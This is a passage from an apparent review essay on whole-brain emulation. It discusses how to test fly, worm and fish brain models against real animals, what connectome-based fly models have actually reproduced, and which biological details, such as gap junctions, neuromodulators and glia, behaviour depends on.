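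Most models beat simple guesses, but not always by much. One such guess was each neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same display. When models had only four past images and had to predict the 32nd image after them, 53 of 120 runs beat this average. With more past images, a model called Time-Mix scored about as well as any other. It predicts each neuron only from that neuron's own past, so it is plainly not a brain, where neurons affect each other.

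The best possible score on *ZAPBench* is also unknown, because brains are partly random and nobody knows how large a perfect model's errors would be. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that software written by an AI system, without using the fish's wiring, has since outperformed the original models at every forecast distance except one step ahead. This is progress in forecasting, but it doesn't show that the software captures how the fish's brain works.

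Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested whether models that predict a brain's activity also explain it. They used a simulated fish, whose circuit they knew exactly, and tried to predict the activity of its 36 neural units. An AI system wrote and improved candidate models using data from three visual stimuli. Its best models predicted new data from those stimuli very accurately, but they failed on a fourth stimulus and their internal connections were wrong. When the researchers gave the system a list of which units were connected, it found models that worked on the fourth stimulus and had roughly the right connection strengths.

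Even a correct model can fail a badly designed test. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the simulated fish's true circuit without the fish's visual input, it predicted activity less accurately than a simple average of past activity did. The circuit depends on sensory input, so its activity faded while the activity it was meant to predict continued. A fair test therefore gives the model the same sensory input the animal received.

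Knowing how a brain's neurons are connected helps in modeling it, but doesn't determine which model is right. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar, theorists at Columbia University, studied this with pairs of artificial networks, in which a "teacher" network stood in for the brain and a "student" network served as the model. The student had the same connections with the same strengths, but had to learn the properties of each neuron, such as how easily it becomes active. Many different students learned to reproduce the teacher's output, often with different internal activity. Training the student to also match recordings from a small sample of the teacher's neurons was enough to make its other neurons behave correctly, but if the sample was too small, many models still fit.

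That is encouraging for emulation, because it suggests that researchers needn't record every neuron. But the students started with the exact strength of every connection, whereas fly modellers have only the synapse counts from a connectome.

### Silencing and stimulating neurons

Recordings show which neurons are active together, but not which ones cause the activity. Suppose neurons A and B both become active when a fly turns left. A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both, and models of either arrangement could predict the recordings equally well. But silencing A should quiet B only if A drives B. Biologists can do this in living flies with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Zanichelli and colleagues want future tests of emulations to include such interventions, because recordings alone often can't determine a model's parameters.

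An inaccurate model can still score well if experimenters choose carelessly which neurons to test. Silencing one neuron often has no visible effect, since others do the same job. If silencing 90 of 100 tested neurons doesn't change the fly's behavior, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 90% of the time. Experimenters can avoid this by scoring the neurons that do change behavior separately from the rest. They should also test some neurons chosen at random, because a model could contain the correct path from tasting sugar to feeding and be wrong about most of the brain.

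### New situations and learning

A new situation can reveal that a model has copied only an animal's usual responses. For Eon's fly, this might be a large shadow that approaches while the fly is eating. In the brain model, the neurons that detect approaching objects do activate neurons involved in escape, but Eon has not connected the escape neurons to the body.

A new situation is a strong test only if it differs substantially from those the model learned from. A model that learned from patterns drifting left and right may handle a diagonal pattern without containing the right circuit. People who did not build the model should therefore choose the tests, and the tests should combine things the builders treated separately, such as food and danger.

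Learning is the hardest test because the model has to change in the right way. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by whether they learn over seconds, days or years. In a standard experiment, a fly smells an odour while receiving electric shocks, and later avoids that odour. Eon's fly would fail because its synapses never change. But a modeller could attach an ordinary learning program to almost any fly model and teach it to avoid an odour, so the test also has to check how the fly learns. Real flies remember longer when there are breaks between training sessions, and they gradually forget. An emulation should do both without anyone programming it to.

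### The species or the individual

Linssen and Koene distinguish between a model that matches fruit flies in general and one that matches the particular fly whose brain was scanned. Flies have very similar brains, so a general model may be enough to reproduce feeding or escape, but it would not contain what the scanned fly had learned.

Eon's fly is not a copy of any particular fly. Its main wiring comes from one female, but its visual model is a template built from a circuit that repeats across the visual system. Its body comes from a scan of a different fly, and its walking controllers imitate real flies' movements.

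To test for an individual match, researchers would have to study the animal before scanning it. They could train one fly to avoid odour A and another to avoid odour B, scan both, and build the two emulations by the same procedure. Someone would then try to match each emulation to its fly without knowing which was which. Guessing would match one pair correctly half the time, but would match all of ten pairs correctly only once in 1,024 attempts. Researchers very rarely have both recordings and wiring from the same animal. The *ZAPBench* fish is a promising exception, because Lueckmann and colleagues scanned its brain after recording from it and are now reconstructing the connections.

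A general match is enough for someone who wants a fast fly emulation to control a robot, or who wants to learn which details a mouse model can leave out. The individual match matters to people who hope to preserve a particular mind.

### Controls

Several inexpensive controls would make demonstrations like Eon's much more informative.

One check is to run the three-rule script in the same body and virtual world as the brain model. If viewers can't tell the two apart, the test is too easy.

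A rewired control keeps each neuron's number and sign of connections but shuffles its partners. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested this kind of comparison to The Transmitter, asking whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. A modeller would make, say, 99 shuffled versions and test each in the same way, with the same body. If the wiring made no difference, the real connectome would have a 1% chance of scoring best out of the 100. For a fair comparison, the modeller must tune the shuffled networks as carefully as the real one. If the real connectome beats them all, this shows that the wiring matters, but not that the rest of the model is right.

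Replaying a model's commands can show whether it uses its senses. The experimenter records every command the brain model sends during a run in which the animal finds food, then disconnects the senses and sends the same commands to the body again. If the world hasn't changed, the replay will do about as well as the original run. If the experimenter moves the food, a model that steers by taste should still find it, but the replayed commands will take the body to the old location. The *Beat Saber* fly would probably have done badly on this test, since it had learned one track and hardly used its vision.

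Finally, the modellers should write down the tests, the pass marks and the number of runs before they begin, and publish all the results. Otherwise they can try many settings and show only a video of the best run.

### A standard for "the same behaviour"

Before modellers simplify anything, they need a definition of "the same qualitative behaviour" that a model can fail to meet, so that they can check whether the simplified model still behaves like the animal.

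One way is to compare how often the model and real flies do each thing. For a given situation, let p(a) be the fraction of trials in which real flies take action a, and q(a) the fraction in which the model does. The difference between them is

D = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where the sum runs over all the actions on the list. D is 0 if the model and the flies behave alike and 1 if they never do the same thing. To include timing, the experimenter can count "feeds within one second" and "feeds later" as different actions.

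Suppose hungry flies extend their mouthparts towards sugar in 90% of trials and the model does so in 80%. Then D is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Whether this is good enough depends on how much flies differ from each other. The model is within the normal range if individual flies often differ from the average fly by 0.15, but not if they rarely differ by more than 0.02.

The experimenters also need enough trials. If the true rate is 90%, an estimate from 10 trials has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which would hide the difference in this example. With 400 trials the standard error is 1.5 points.

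A model would meet the standard if D stayed within the normal range of real flies in every situation on a list fixed in advance, and if the script and the rewired controls failed the same list. A reasonable list for a fly might look like this:

| Situation | What real flies do | False model it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar, then sugar mixed with something bitter | feed on the first, mostly refuse the second | a rule that says "sugar means feed" |
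| Sugar again after a large meal | respond less | a brain with no hunger |
| Dust over the whole body | clean the head before the wings | a single switch for grooming |
| A dark object approaching from different sides | freeze or escape | a model whose vision is only for show |
| Steering neurons silenced on one side | turn differently | a body that steers without the brain |
| A male meets a female | courts her and sings with one wing | a model built only around feeding |
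| An odour paired with shocks, tested a day later | avoid the odour | a brain whose synapses never change |
| A combination kept secret from the builders | measured separately in real flies | a model tuned to pass the list |

No fly model in Eon's style could pass all of these tests, and some purposes don't require it. A robot controller, for example, may not need to reproduce courtship. The silencing tests matter more for applying the results to mice, because they check the neurons themselves.

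Since simplification tends to preserve only what the tests measure, modellers should keep some tests unused until they have finished simplifying.

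## What worm and fly models have reproduced

No published model yet passes all the tests in the table above, but modellers have reproduced particular behaviours, such as feeding on sugar or crawling towards food. Whether these successes support the first premise, that people can model a small brain well enough for it to work, depends on where each behaviour came from. It may come from the measured wiring, from numbers that the modellers adjusted until the behaviour appeared, or from rules that they wrote by hand.

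### The worm and the zebrafish

Researchers have had a complete connectome of the worm since 1986 but have struggled to simulate the animal. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University described a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head but did little else, Asterisk reports. The group didn't know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm react like a real one. Many other values might have produced the same reaction, so it couldn't show that the chosen values were right.

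OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began as a New Year's resolution the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in January 2010. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular open-source engine that lets contributors replace one part of the simulated worm without rebuilding the rest. By 2018, when Sarma and colleagues published an overview also called *OpenWorm*, the project had connected c302, a framework for building networks of neurons, to Sibernetic, which simulates a soft body in fluid or gel. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), these early versions were largely open-loop, meaning the body's movements did not change what the worm sensed.

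The main obstacle was missing data on synapse strengths and firing thresholds. For decades, researchers could measure them only by attaching electrodes to single cells, about three at a time. The 1986 map was also pieced together from five worms. David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to stimulate neurons in living worms with light, many thousands of times, and learn from the responses. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

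The worm is also harder to model than one might expect from its 302 neurons, because many of them don't spike and errors in single cells are unlikely to average out. The connectome also poorly predicts how activity spreads through living worms, which Shiu and colleagues take as a sign that signals outside the synapses matter.

BAAIWorm is the most detailed recent model, and it does close the loop between brain, body and environment. Lei Ma's team published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It simulates the 136 neurons involved in sensing and locomotion, with realistic shapes and ion channels. The network was at first accurate only in structure, according to a passage from the paper reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain,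 body and environment interactions*. To get realistic activity, the team adjusted the strengths of the connections and even their polarities (whether each one excites or inhibits).

The team reported that, after these adjustments, the worm zigzagged towards food as real worms do. Others had trouble getting the same result. *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)*, a blog post by miscellaneousstuff about a six-week attempt in 2025, reports that the worm's distance from the food consistently diverged from what it should have been. The bloggers discussed this with one of the paper's authors, but the post doesn't establish whether the model or their reproduction was at fault. Even if the zigzag is reproducible, BAAIWorm covers only one kind of behaviour and fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

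Other worm models include more neurons or more data, but not both. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* presents modWorm, software that combines the complete connectome with seven biophysical modules. Its simulated worm crawls forwards or backwards when the modeller stimulates the appropriate neurons. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's changing posture from recordings of its neurons. Each recording covers only some of the neurons, so the model uses a few behavioural states instead of representing every neuron.

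Current proposals therefore begin with better measurements. Asterisk's essay suggests filming whole brains in thousands of worms, using fast microscopes that light one thin sheet of tissue at a time, then using software to search for equations that describe each neuron and connection. The detail-first strategy has the same aim. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention proposals to stimulate neurons systematically across the whole nervous system. Light penetrates only about 0.75 millimetres into tissue, which limits whole-brain filming to worms, flies and larval fish.

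Researchers can record nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but its connectome was still unfinished in 2025. The cost of mapping it is no longer prohibitive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate roughly $100 per neuron, or about $10 million for a fish with 100,000 neurons, compared with $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map. For now, fish models mostly predict neural activity from past activity, though *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also cites work in which virtual fish with bodies reproduced brain-wide patterns of activity. Until the connectome is finished, researchers can't test how much of a fish's behaviour follows from its wiring.

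### Feeding and grooming in the fly brain

Fly modellers have had more success with much cruder neuron models. Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model has one free parameter, which sets how strongly each synapse affects the receiving neuron. They chose its value so that sugar would activate the feeding neuron MN9. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, many of them on living flies, and report in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* that 91% were correct.

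Most of the 164 predictions were tested in one experiment, in which researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for the mouthparts to extend. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but always predicting no extension would have been right about 87%, since only 14 types caused it. The stronger evidence for the model is that it identified 10 of those 14 with only one false positive. Without this experiment, its accuracy is 84%.

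Some of the model's predictions were also surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt, and nobody had described their effect on feeding. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but not completely if the sugar was strong. Both predictions held in living flies. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same target, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Despite these similar counts, the model predicted that only the better-connected group would strongly activate the target, and imaging confirmed this. The model also identified three inhibitory neurons that may explain the difference by cancelling the other group's effect.

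These results depend on the measured connection strengths. When the researchers shuffled them at random, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, down from all 100.

The model fails to reproduce the effect of a neuron type called Phantom, which makes real flies feed, apparently by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so inhibiting one changes nothing. The model also fails to reproduce the effect of another type, Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out.

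### Motion vision

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron that process motion. The fly's eye is built from hundreds of nearly identical columns, so they repeated the wiring of a small patch across the eye, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring determined which neurons connect and with how many synapses. That left 734 unknown numbers to fit: how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

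Lappalainen and colleagues found the unknowns by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from real neurons. A second network read out the direction of motion, but it received only one instant at a time, so the fly network had to compare one instant with the next. The researchers trained 50 copies and checked the best ten against the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to brightening or darkening light. They also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which biologists already knew to be the fly's motion detectors.

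The wiring and the training were both necessary. With the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, the network got the light and dark preferences right but did poorly on direction. Networks built only from which cell types connect, without the cell-by-cell wiring, did poorly even after training.

Even the two together left room for error. In the fly, one kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion. In some of the 50 copies it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in others it had no preference. The average error on the training task was 5.297 for the upward group, 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. The correct group's error was only 0.4% lower than that of the group with the direction reversed, so the task barely distinguished between them. A recording from a single cell type would have been enough to show which group was correct.

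### An untrained brain and nerve cord

Shiu's model covers only the brain, so it includes neurons that command leg movements but not the legs' motor neurons. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended the approach to BANC, a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord. Their network has 172,433 units, about 6,400 of which represent non-neuronal cells and hardly ever fire. They kept every parameter value from Shiu's model, including the strength per synapse, and trained nothing. Anything the network itself gets right must therefore come from the wiring and those few borrowed values.

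Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose jobs biologists already know. They stimulated the neurons at one end, measured the activity at the other, and repeated the test on a rewired control. They had written down the pass marks beforehand. Seven pathways met every criterion:

- sugar activating the feeding neuron, and bitter taste suppressing it
- two combinations of visual neurons activating the giant fibre, which triggers an escape jump when something approaches
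- two types of steering neuron sending more activity to the legs on their own side
- a grooming command reaching the front legs

Four more pathways passed only in part or under special conditions, and four failed. The main predictor of success was the pathway's share of its target's input. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of the target's synapses passed if the stimulation was strong enough, while those that supplied 0.03% or less did not.

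The jump was one of the conditional cases. The giant fibre has at most eight chemical synapses with the jump muscle's motor neuron on each side, and it takes about 160 to make a resting neuron fire. In real flies, the giant fibre excites the motor neuron mainly through gap junctions, which the connectome doesn't include. When the researchers added the equivalent of 208 synapses on each side by hand, the motor neuron fired every time the giant fibre did.

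In the two steering results, the simulated fly turns away from the stimulated neuron, because more activity on one side of the body lengthens the strides there. Real flies turn towards it, because the steering neuron DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side. DNa02 can do this only if the leg neurons are already active, since a silent neuron can't become less active. Shiu's model had failed on Phantom for the same reason. When every neuron received a little background input, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, but by slightly less than the pass mark.

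The taste response was also much weaker than in Shiu's model. When the researchers stimulated the sugar neurons 200 times a second, MN9 fired about twice a second, compared with more than 90 times in the older model. The synapse count may partly explain this. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) simulated the same female fly using a higher count of her synapses, 41.8 million instead of 35.7 million, and MN9 responded at least ten times as strongly as it had for Minnick's team. For the male map released in September 2026, which contains 124 million synapses among a similar number of neurons, he had to reduce the push per synapse from 0.275 to 0.18 millivolts to keep the activity selective. The push evidently depends on how many synapses a particular map's software detects and is not a constant of fly biology.

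### The odour code

The simulation differed most from a living fly in its sense of smell. Odours activate receptor neurons, which pass the signal to projection neurons and then to about 4,500 Kenyon cells in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. In a living fly, only 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells respond to an odour. Different odours therefore activate largely different cells, and the fly can learn about each odour separately. In the simulation, 68% of the Kenyon cells responded to either of two test odours, and the most active cells were almost the same for both. About the same percentage kept firing after the input stopped.

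The cause was a loop in which certain local neurons excite the projection neurons, which excite them in turn. In real flies, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition is stronger overall, but the model treats all of these local neurons' chemical synapses as fully excitatory. When Minnick and colleagues scaled the output of this class of 105 neurons to 0.15 times its original strength, the share of active Kenyon cells fell to about 6%. They chose 0.15 by a rule fixed in advance, but the rule's target was a realistic share of active cells, so the 6% is a fit and not a prediction. The map's software had labelled a pair of inhibitory neurons as excitatory, and correcting this known error reduced the share only to 42%.

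### Finding odours

Minnick and colleagues then put the original network, with its overactive Kenyon cells, into the NeuroMechFly body. Twenty simulated flies each explored nine arenas with walls and 32 odour sources in all. They reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% with the rewired control. When the intact flies' leg commands were replayed from a start rotated by 30 degrees, the flies reached 2%.

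The gap between 95% and 18% looks like strong evidence that the fly's wiring can navigate. But a hand-written rule did the steering. Every 50 milliseconds the program compared the odour on the left and right of the head and shortened the strides on the stronger side, multiplying them by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

Here e is the difference between the two sides, amplified so that a difference of 0.3% gives 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The program took e directly from the arena. The network supplied only v, its "valence", which is the activity of mushroom body output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. The intact network's valence was 1.41.

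With e near 1 and v at 1.41, the formula fell below zero, so the program set the stride multiplier on one side to its minimum of 0.3, and the fly turned sharply towards the odour. In the rewired control, v was only 0.11, so the strides on that side stayed at 91% of their length and the fly barely turned. The turn hardly depended on the network sensing where the odour was. A 0.3% difference between the two sides changed the receptor neurons' firing rate from 120 times a second to 120.24 on one side and 119.76 on the other. The network's mushroom body output was also nearly the same in all 180 runs, so v was almost constant.

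Muñoz Arias tested this directly by rebuilding the experiment, though he had to fill some gaps in the published description. His flies reached fewer sources, which he had decided beforehand would count as failing to reproduce the score. But the pattern was the same until he fixed v at 1 in every network.

| Average sources reached, of 32 | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias | Muñoz Arias, v fixed at 1 |
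|---|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Rewired control | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | not applicable |

With v fixed, a scrambled brain and a brain without a working mushroom body both found odours as well as the real one. When Muñoz Arias switched the steering rule off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. Minnick and colleagues had seen much the same in a smaller test, where fixing v restored navigation in both damaged networks. They state that their results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

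The measured wiring carried odour signals through four layers of neurons and produced a strong preference for approach. The rewired control couldn't, but it was a weak comparison because shuffling its wiring left its mushroom body almost silent. The replays show that the flies needed sensory feedback, most of which reached the legs through the hand-written rules.

### Learned avoidance

In a real fly, punishment releases dopamine in parts of the mushroom body, where it weakens the synapses from recently active Kenyon cells. If those synapses had been driving approach, the odour that activated the cells will then drive approach less, and the fly may avoid it instead.

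Minnick and colleagues added a version of this rule to 8,377 of the connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons. While a simulated fly searched for an odour source, they switched on a punishment signal that weakened each connection according to how active its two neurons were. After six training episodes of up to six seconds, the output neurons that promote approach fired 37 spikes per step, down from 103, while those that promote avoidance stayed at about 50. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies reached the source before training, but none did afterwards, and they turned away from it.

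A control experiment showed that the flies hadn't learned anything about the odour, because they avoided it just as much when they were punished without it. Most Kenyon cells fired all the time, so punishment weakened nearly all the connections whatever the fly was smelling. In the version with the local neurons scaled to 0.15, few Kenyon cells fired without an odour, and the result was much closer to real learning. None of the 20 flies punished in the presence of the odour reached its source, while all 20 punished without it did.

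In tests without a body, this version also generalised plausibly. Each odour activated five types of receptor. Training weakened the effect on the output neurons of an odour that shared three of these types with the trained odour by 70 to 96% as much as it weakened the effect of the trained odour itself. For an odour that shared none, the figure was 13 to 28%.

This is the best demonstration so far of learning in a simulated fly with a measured connectome, but it needed a good deal of help from the researchers, who supplied the punishment signal. In a real fly, that signal comes from its own dopamine neurons. A steering rule then converted negative valence into a turn away from the odour. The choice of output neurons also mattered. When the researchers let punishment weaken every connection and added up all the output neurons instead of subtracting one group from the other, 19 of 20 trained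 flies still went to the odour. The learning rule also can't restore a weakened synapse, so the simulated fly can't forget.

### What the wiring does without help

Muñoz Arias ran the female and male connectomes in simulated bodies and recorded what appeared in each. Real flies do everything in the table.

| Behaviour | Female map | Male map |
|---|---|---|
| Extends mouthparts when they touch sugar | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
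| Extends mouthparts when the feet touch sugar | no | no |
| Resists a push on a leg joint | in one direction | in both directions |
| Signals take-off when an object approaches | never | 16 of 16 runs per condition |
| Backs away when something touches an antenna | no | 27 of 32 runs |
| Produces a stepping rhythm in each leg | about 3 of 6 legs, with firing-rate units | about 5 of 6 legs, with firing-rate units |
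| Stands and walks on six legs | no | no |
| Stays upright in flight | no | no |

Some of the successes relied on added components. The take-off signal required Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model of the visual system, and a hand-written walking controller carried out the backward steps. The stepping rhythm almost never appeared with spiking neurons. In flight, the wiring could set the power of the wingbeat and command turns, but without a trained controller the fly tipped over within about a quarter of a second.

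The differences between the maps are a reason for caution about results from a single animal. Part of the female's left visual system is incomplete, which may explain why she never tried to escape. The failure with sugar on the feet is more informative because it occurs with both maps. The path from the feet to MN9 takes three or four steps instead of two, and its excitation is 20 to 500 times weaker per cell, so a model that uses synapse counts as strengths can't carry the signal.

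Feeding and the leg reflex are the clearest cases of behaviour that follows from wiring, given a simple neuron model and a suitable strength per synapse. The connectome can also produce some commands to escape, groom or turn, but it has not yet produced walking, stable flight or navigation by itself. Training the network to control a body, as Jin and colleagues did with a fly connectome, can produce coordinated movement. However, such training can succeed even with the wrong wiring, since a worm connectome also learned to walk in a fly's body.

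The first premise is well supported for short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, but has little support for a whole animal. That support comes from point-neuron models. BAAIWorm has the kind of detailed neurons that the three-stage proposal would start from, but its fitted connections and the doubts about its zigzag movement make it a poor reference model.

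## Which biological details behaviour depends on

The fly models that reproduce the feeding response to sugar contain no neuron shapes, gap junctions or hormones, so the simplest form of this reflex doesn't seem to depend on them. Other behaviours do depend on details missing from these models. Biologists find such a detail by disabling it in a living animal and watching what changes, and modellers can do the same in software.

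### Gap junctions

The giant fibre, which triggers the fly's escape jump, runs from the brain to the nerve cord. There it excites the jump muscle's motor neuron directly and the flight muscles' motor neurons through an intermediate neuron. It contacts the jump motor neuron through both a chemical synapse and gap junctions. In *The chemical component of the mixed GF-TTMn synapse in Drosophila melanogaster*, Allen and Murphey (2007) used a mutation to remove the gap junctions in some flies, a toxin to block chemical release from the giant fibre in others, and both in a third group. They then stimulated each fly's brain electrically and recorded from its muscles.

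| Working connections | Delay to jump muscle | Jump muscle responses at 100 stimuli per second | Flight muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.85 ms | 100% | responds |
| Gap junctions only | 0.92 ms | 98% | responds |
| Chemical synapse only | 1.62 ms | 17.5% | silent |
| Neither | no response | none | silent |

Three of the seven flies with only the chemical synapse didn't respond, so the figures in that row come from the other four. The loss also affects behaviour. Biologists found some mutations in this gene by looking for flies that failed to escape when a light went off.

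In a healthy fly, then, the jump hardly needs the chemical synapse, but the fly connectomes record only that synapse and not the gap junction. Like Minnick and colleagues, Muñoz Arias added the missing excitation by hand. In his version, each giant fibre spike raised the jump motor neuron's voltage by 10.5 millivolts, more than the 7 it needs to fire from rest. The motor neuron then fired 0.2 milliseconds after every spike, close to the 0.3 seen in flies. But the flight motor neurons still responded to at most half the spikes with the male connectome and none with the female connectome, so the missing gap junctions were not the only fault in the modelled pathway.

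### Neuropeptides and other modulators

The best measurements of signalling outside the synapses come from the worm. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron every 30 seconds in each of 113 worms, while recording the responses of the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

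They compared these responses with a simulation based on the worm's connectome. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more. But its predictions of response size were worse overall than guessing the average response for every pair. The fit was still poor after they chose the best possible strength and sign for every wired connection.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also release neuropeptides and other chemicals that diffuse to cells they don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms in which this release is impaired. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants, which suggests that those pairs communicate only by diffusion. For example, the neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, yet it activated three types of neuron that the connectome suggested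 it couldn't affect. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, so signalling by diffusion isn't limited to slow changes in the worm's overall state.

The experiment measured neural activity, not behaviour. The worms were immobilised, and their added genes had already made them sluggish. Even so, Randi and colleagues found that their measured map predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the connectome did. They also note that diffusion suits a very small animal and may be slower or weaker in a large brain.

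The link to movement is clearer in crabs, where a small circuit of neurons rhythmically moves the gastric mill, a set of teeth in the stomach. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* (Städele, Heigele and Stein, 2015) shows that modest warming can stop this rhythm in an isolated circuit, because more current leaks through the neurons' membranes. Activating the neurons that supply modulators restores the rhythm.

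The importance of modulators can also depend on how long after their loss the circuit is measured. The crab's stomach has a second rhythm, the pyloric rhythm. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports that the pyloric circuit returns almost to normal about 24 hours after losing its modulatory input. Its neurons adjust to the loss. An emulation with fixed parameters couldn't recover this way, so it may need modulators that a living circuit can eventually do without.

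### Glia

Modellers usually leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as Muñoz Arias did, but at least one behaviour in zebrafish larvae depends on them. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues (2019) put larvae in a virtual world and then stopped the scenery from moving when the larvae swam. After tens of seconds without visible progress, the larvae gave up and stayed passive for a similar time.

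Certain neurons responded to each failed attempt by releasing the neuromodulator noradrenaline onto glial cells called radial astrocytes. As the failures accumulated, calcium built up in the astrocytes until these cells suppressed swimming. The researchers showed that the astrocytes helped cause the passivity by destroying some of them and artificially activating others. An emulated fish without glia might swim normally but never give up, and a test of ordinary swimming wouldn't reveal the fault.

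### Neuron shape and ion channels

Grasshoppers have a neuron that detects approaching objects. Neighbouring parts of the visual scene connect to neighbouring parts of its branches, so the branches preserve the layout of the scene. In *Biophysics of object segmentation in a collision-detecting neuron* (2018), Richard Dewell and Fabrizio Gabbiani found that the neuron responded more strongly to a solid approaching object than to similar darkening scattered across the scene. When they blocked one type of ion channel in its branches, this difference disappeared and the animals were worse at escaping. A point neuron, which is modelled without branches, couldn't make this distinction by itself.

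This evidence comes from one unusually specialised neuron. *Morphological details contribute to neuronal response variability within the same cell type* connects differences in shape to differences in response in other cells. But a different response in one cell needn't change what the animal does, and for most behaviours nobody has done the equivalent of the grasshopper experiment.

Losing a channel can have equally narrow effects. *The Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor Dα7 Is Required for an Escape Behavior* describes flies that lack one type of ion channel, a receptor for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. The flies respond normally to light in other visual tests, but their visually triggered escape jump is defective. The researchers traced a fault to the synapses that activate the flight motor neurons.

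### Synapse strengths and learning

Muñoz Arias shuffled different parts of the wiring to test how much of it feeding depends on. In one set of networks, he swapped connections only among neurons of the same type. The feeding neuron MN9 still responded to sugar, firing 24 to 45 times a second with the female map, compared with 20 for the original wiring. With the male map, the rate barely changed. He then kept every connection in place but shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs. MN9 did not fire with the female map and fired at most 4 times a second with the male map, down from 51. This reflex depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, but not on which individual neurons within a type do so.

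Learning requires the strengths of synapses to change. Flies with a mutation in the *rutabaga* gene lack an enzyme that helps synapses change, and they are poor at learning to avoid an odour paired with shocks. Troy Zars and colleagues (2000), in *Localization of a Short-Term Memory in Drosophila*, restored the gene only in the mushroom body, and short-term memory of the odour returned.

A learning rule may not work until modellers have fixed other parts of the model. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes a point-neuron fly brain that can unlearn an odour, which Minnick's model couldn't do. The modeller reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the odour pathway, because gap junctions carry much of the excitation there in real flies. With this change, and with connections of fewer than five synapses left out, the model reproduced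 only 8 of 13 benchmark results from the original fly model.

### Twenty million stomach circuits

These experiments each remove or change one detail, whereas Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) changed many together in a model of the pyloric circuit. This circuit has about ten neurons, which fire in three groups in a fixed order: the pacemaker neurons (AB and PD), then LP, then PY. The model represents each group as a single neuron without a shape, which has eight kinds of membrane current. Seven inhibitory synapses connect the three model neurons.

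Prinz and her colleagues chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the strengths of their currents. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to a value high enough to override almost everything else in the receiving cell. Then they simulated every combination:

5<sup>6</sup> × 6<sup>4</sup> = 20,250,000 circuits

Of these, 4,047,375, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each cycle and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed only if each feature was within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original total.

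The successful circuits varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals. Two circuits with almost identical rhythms differed at least threefold in every conductance the researchers plotted. Even among circuits whose 15 features all matched within 10%, most synapses varied over the whole range.

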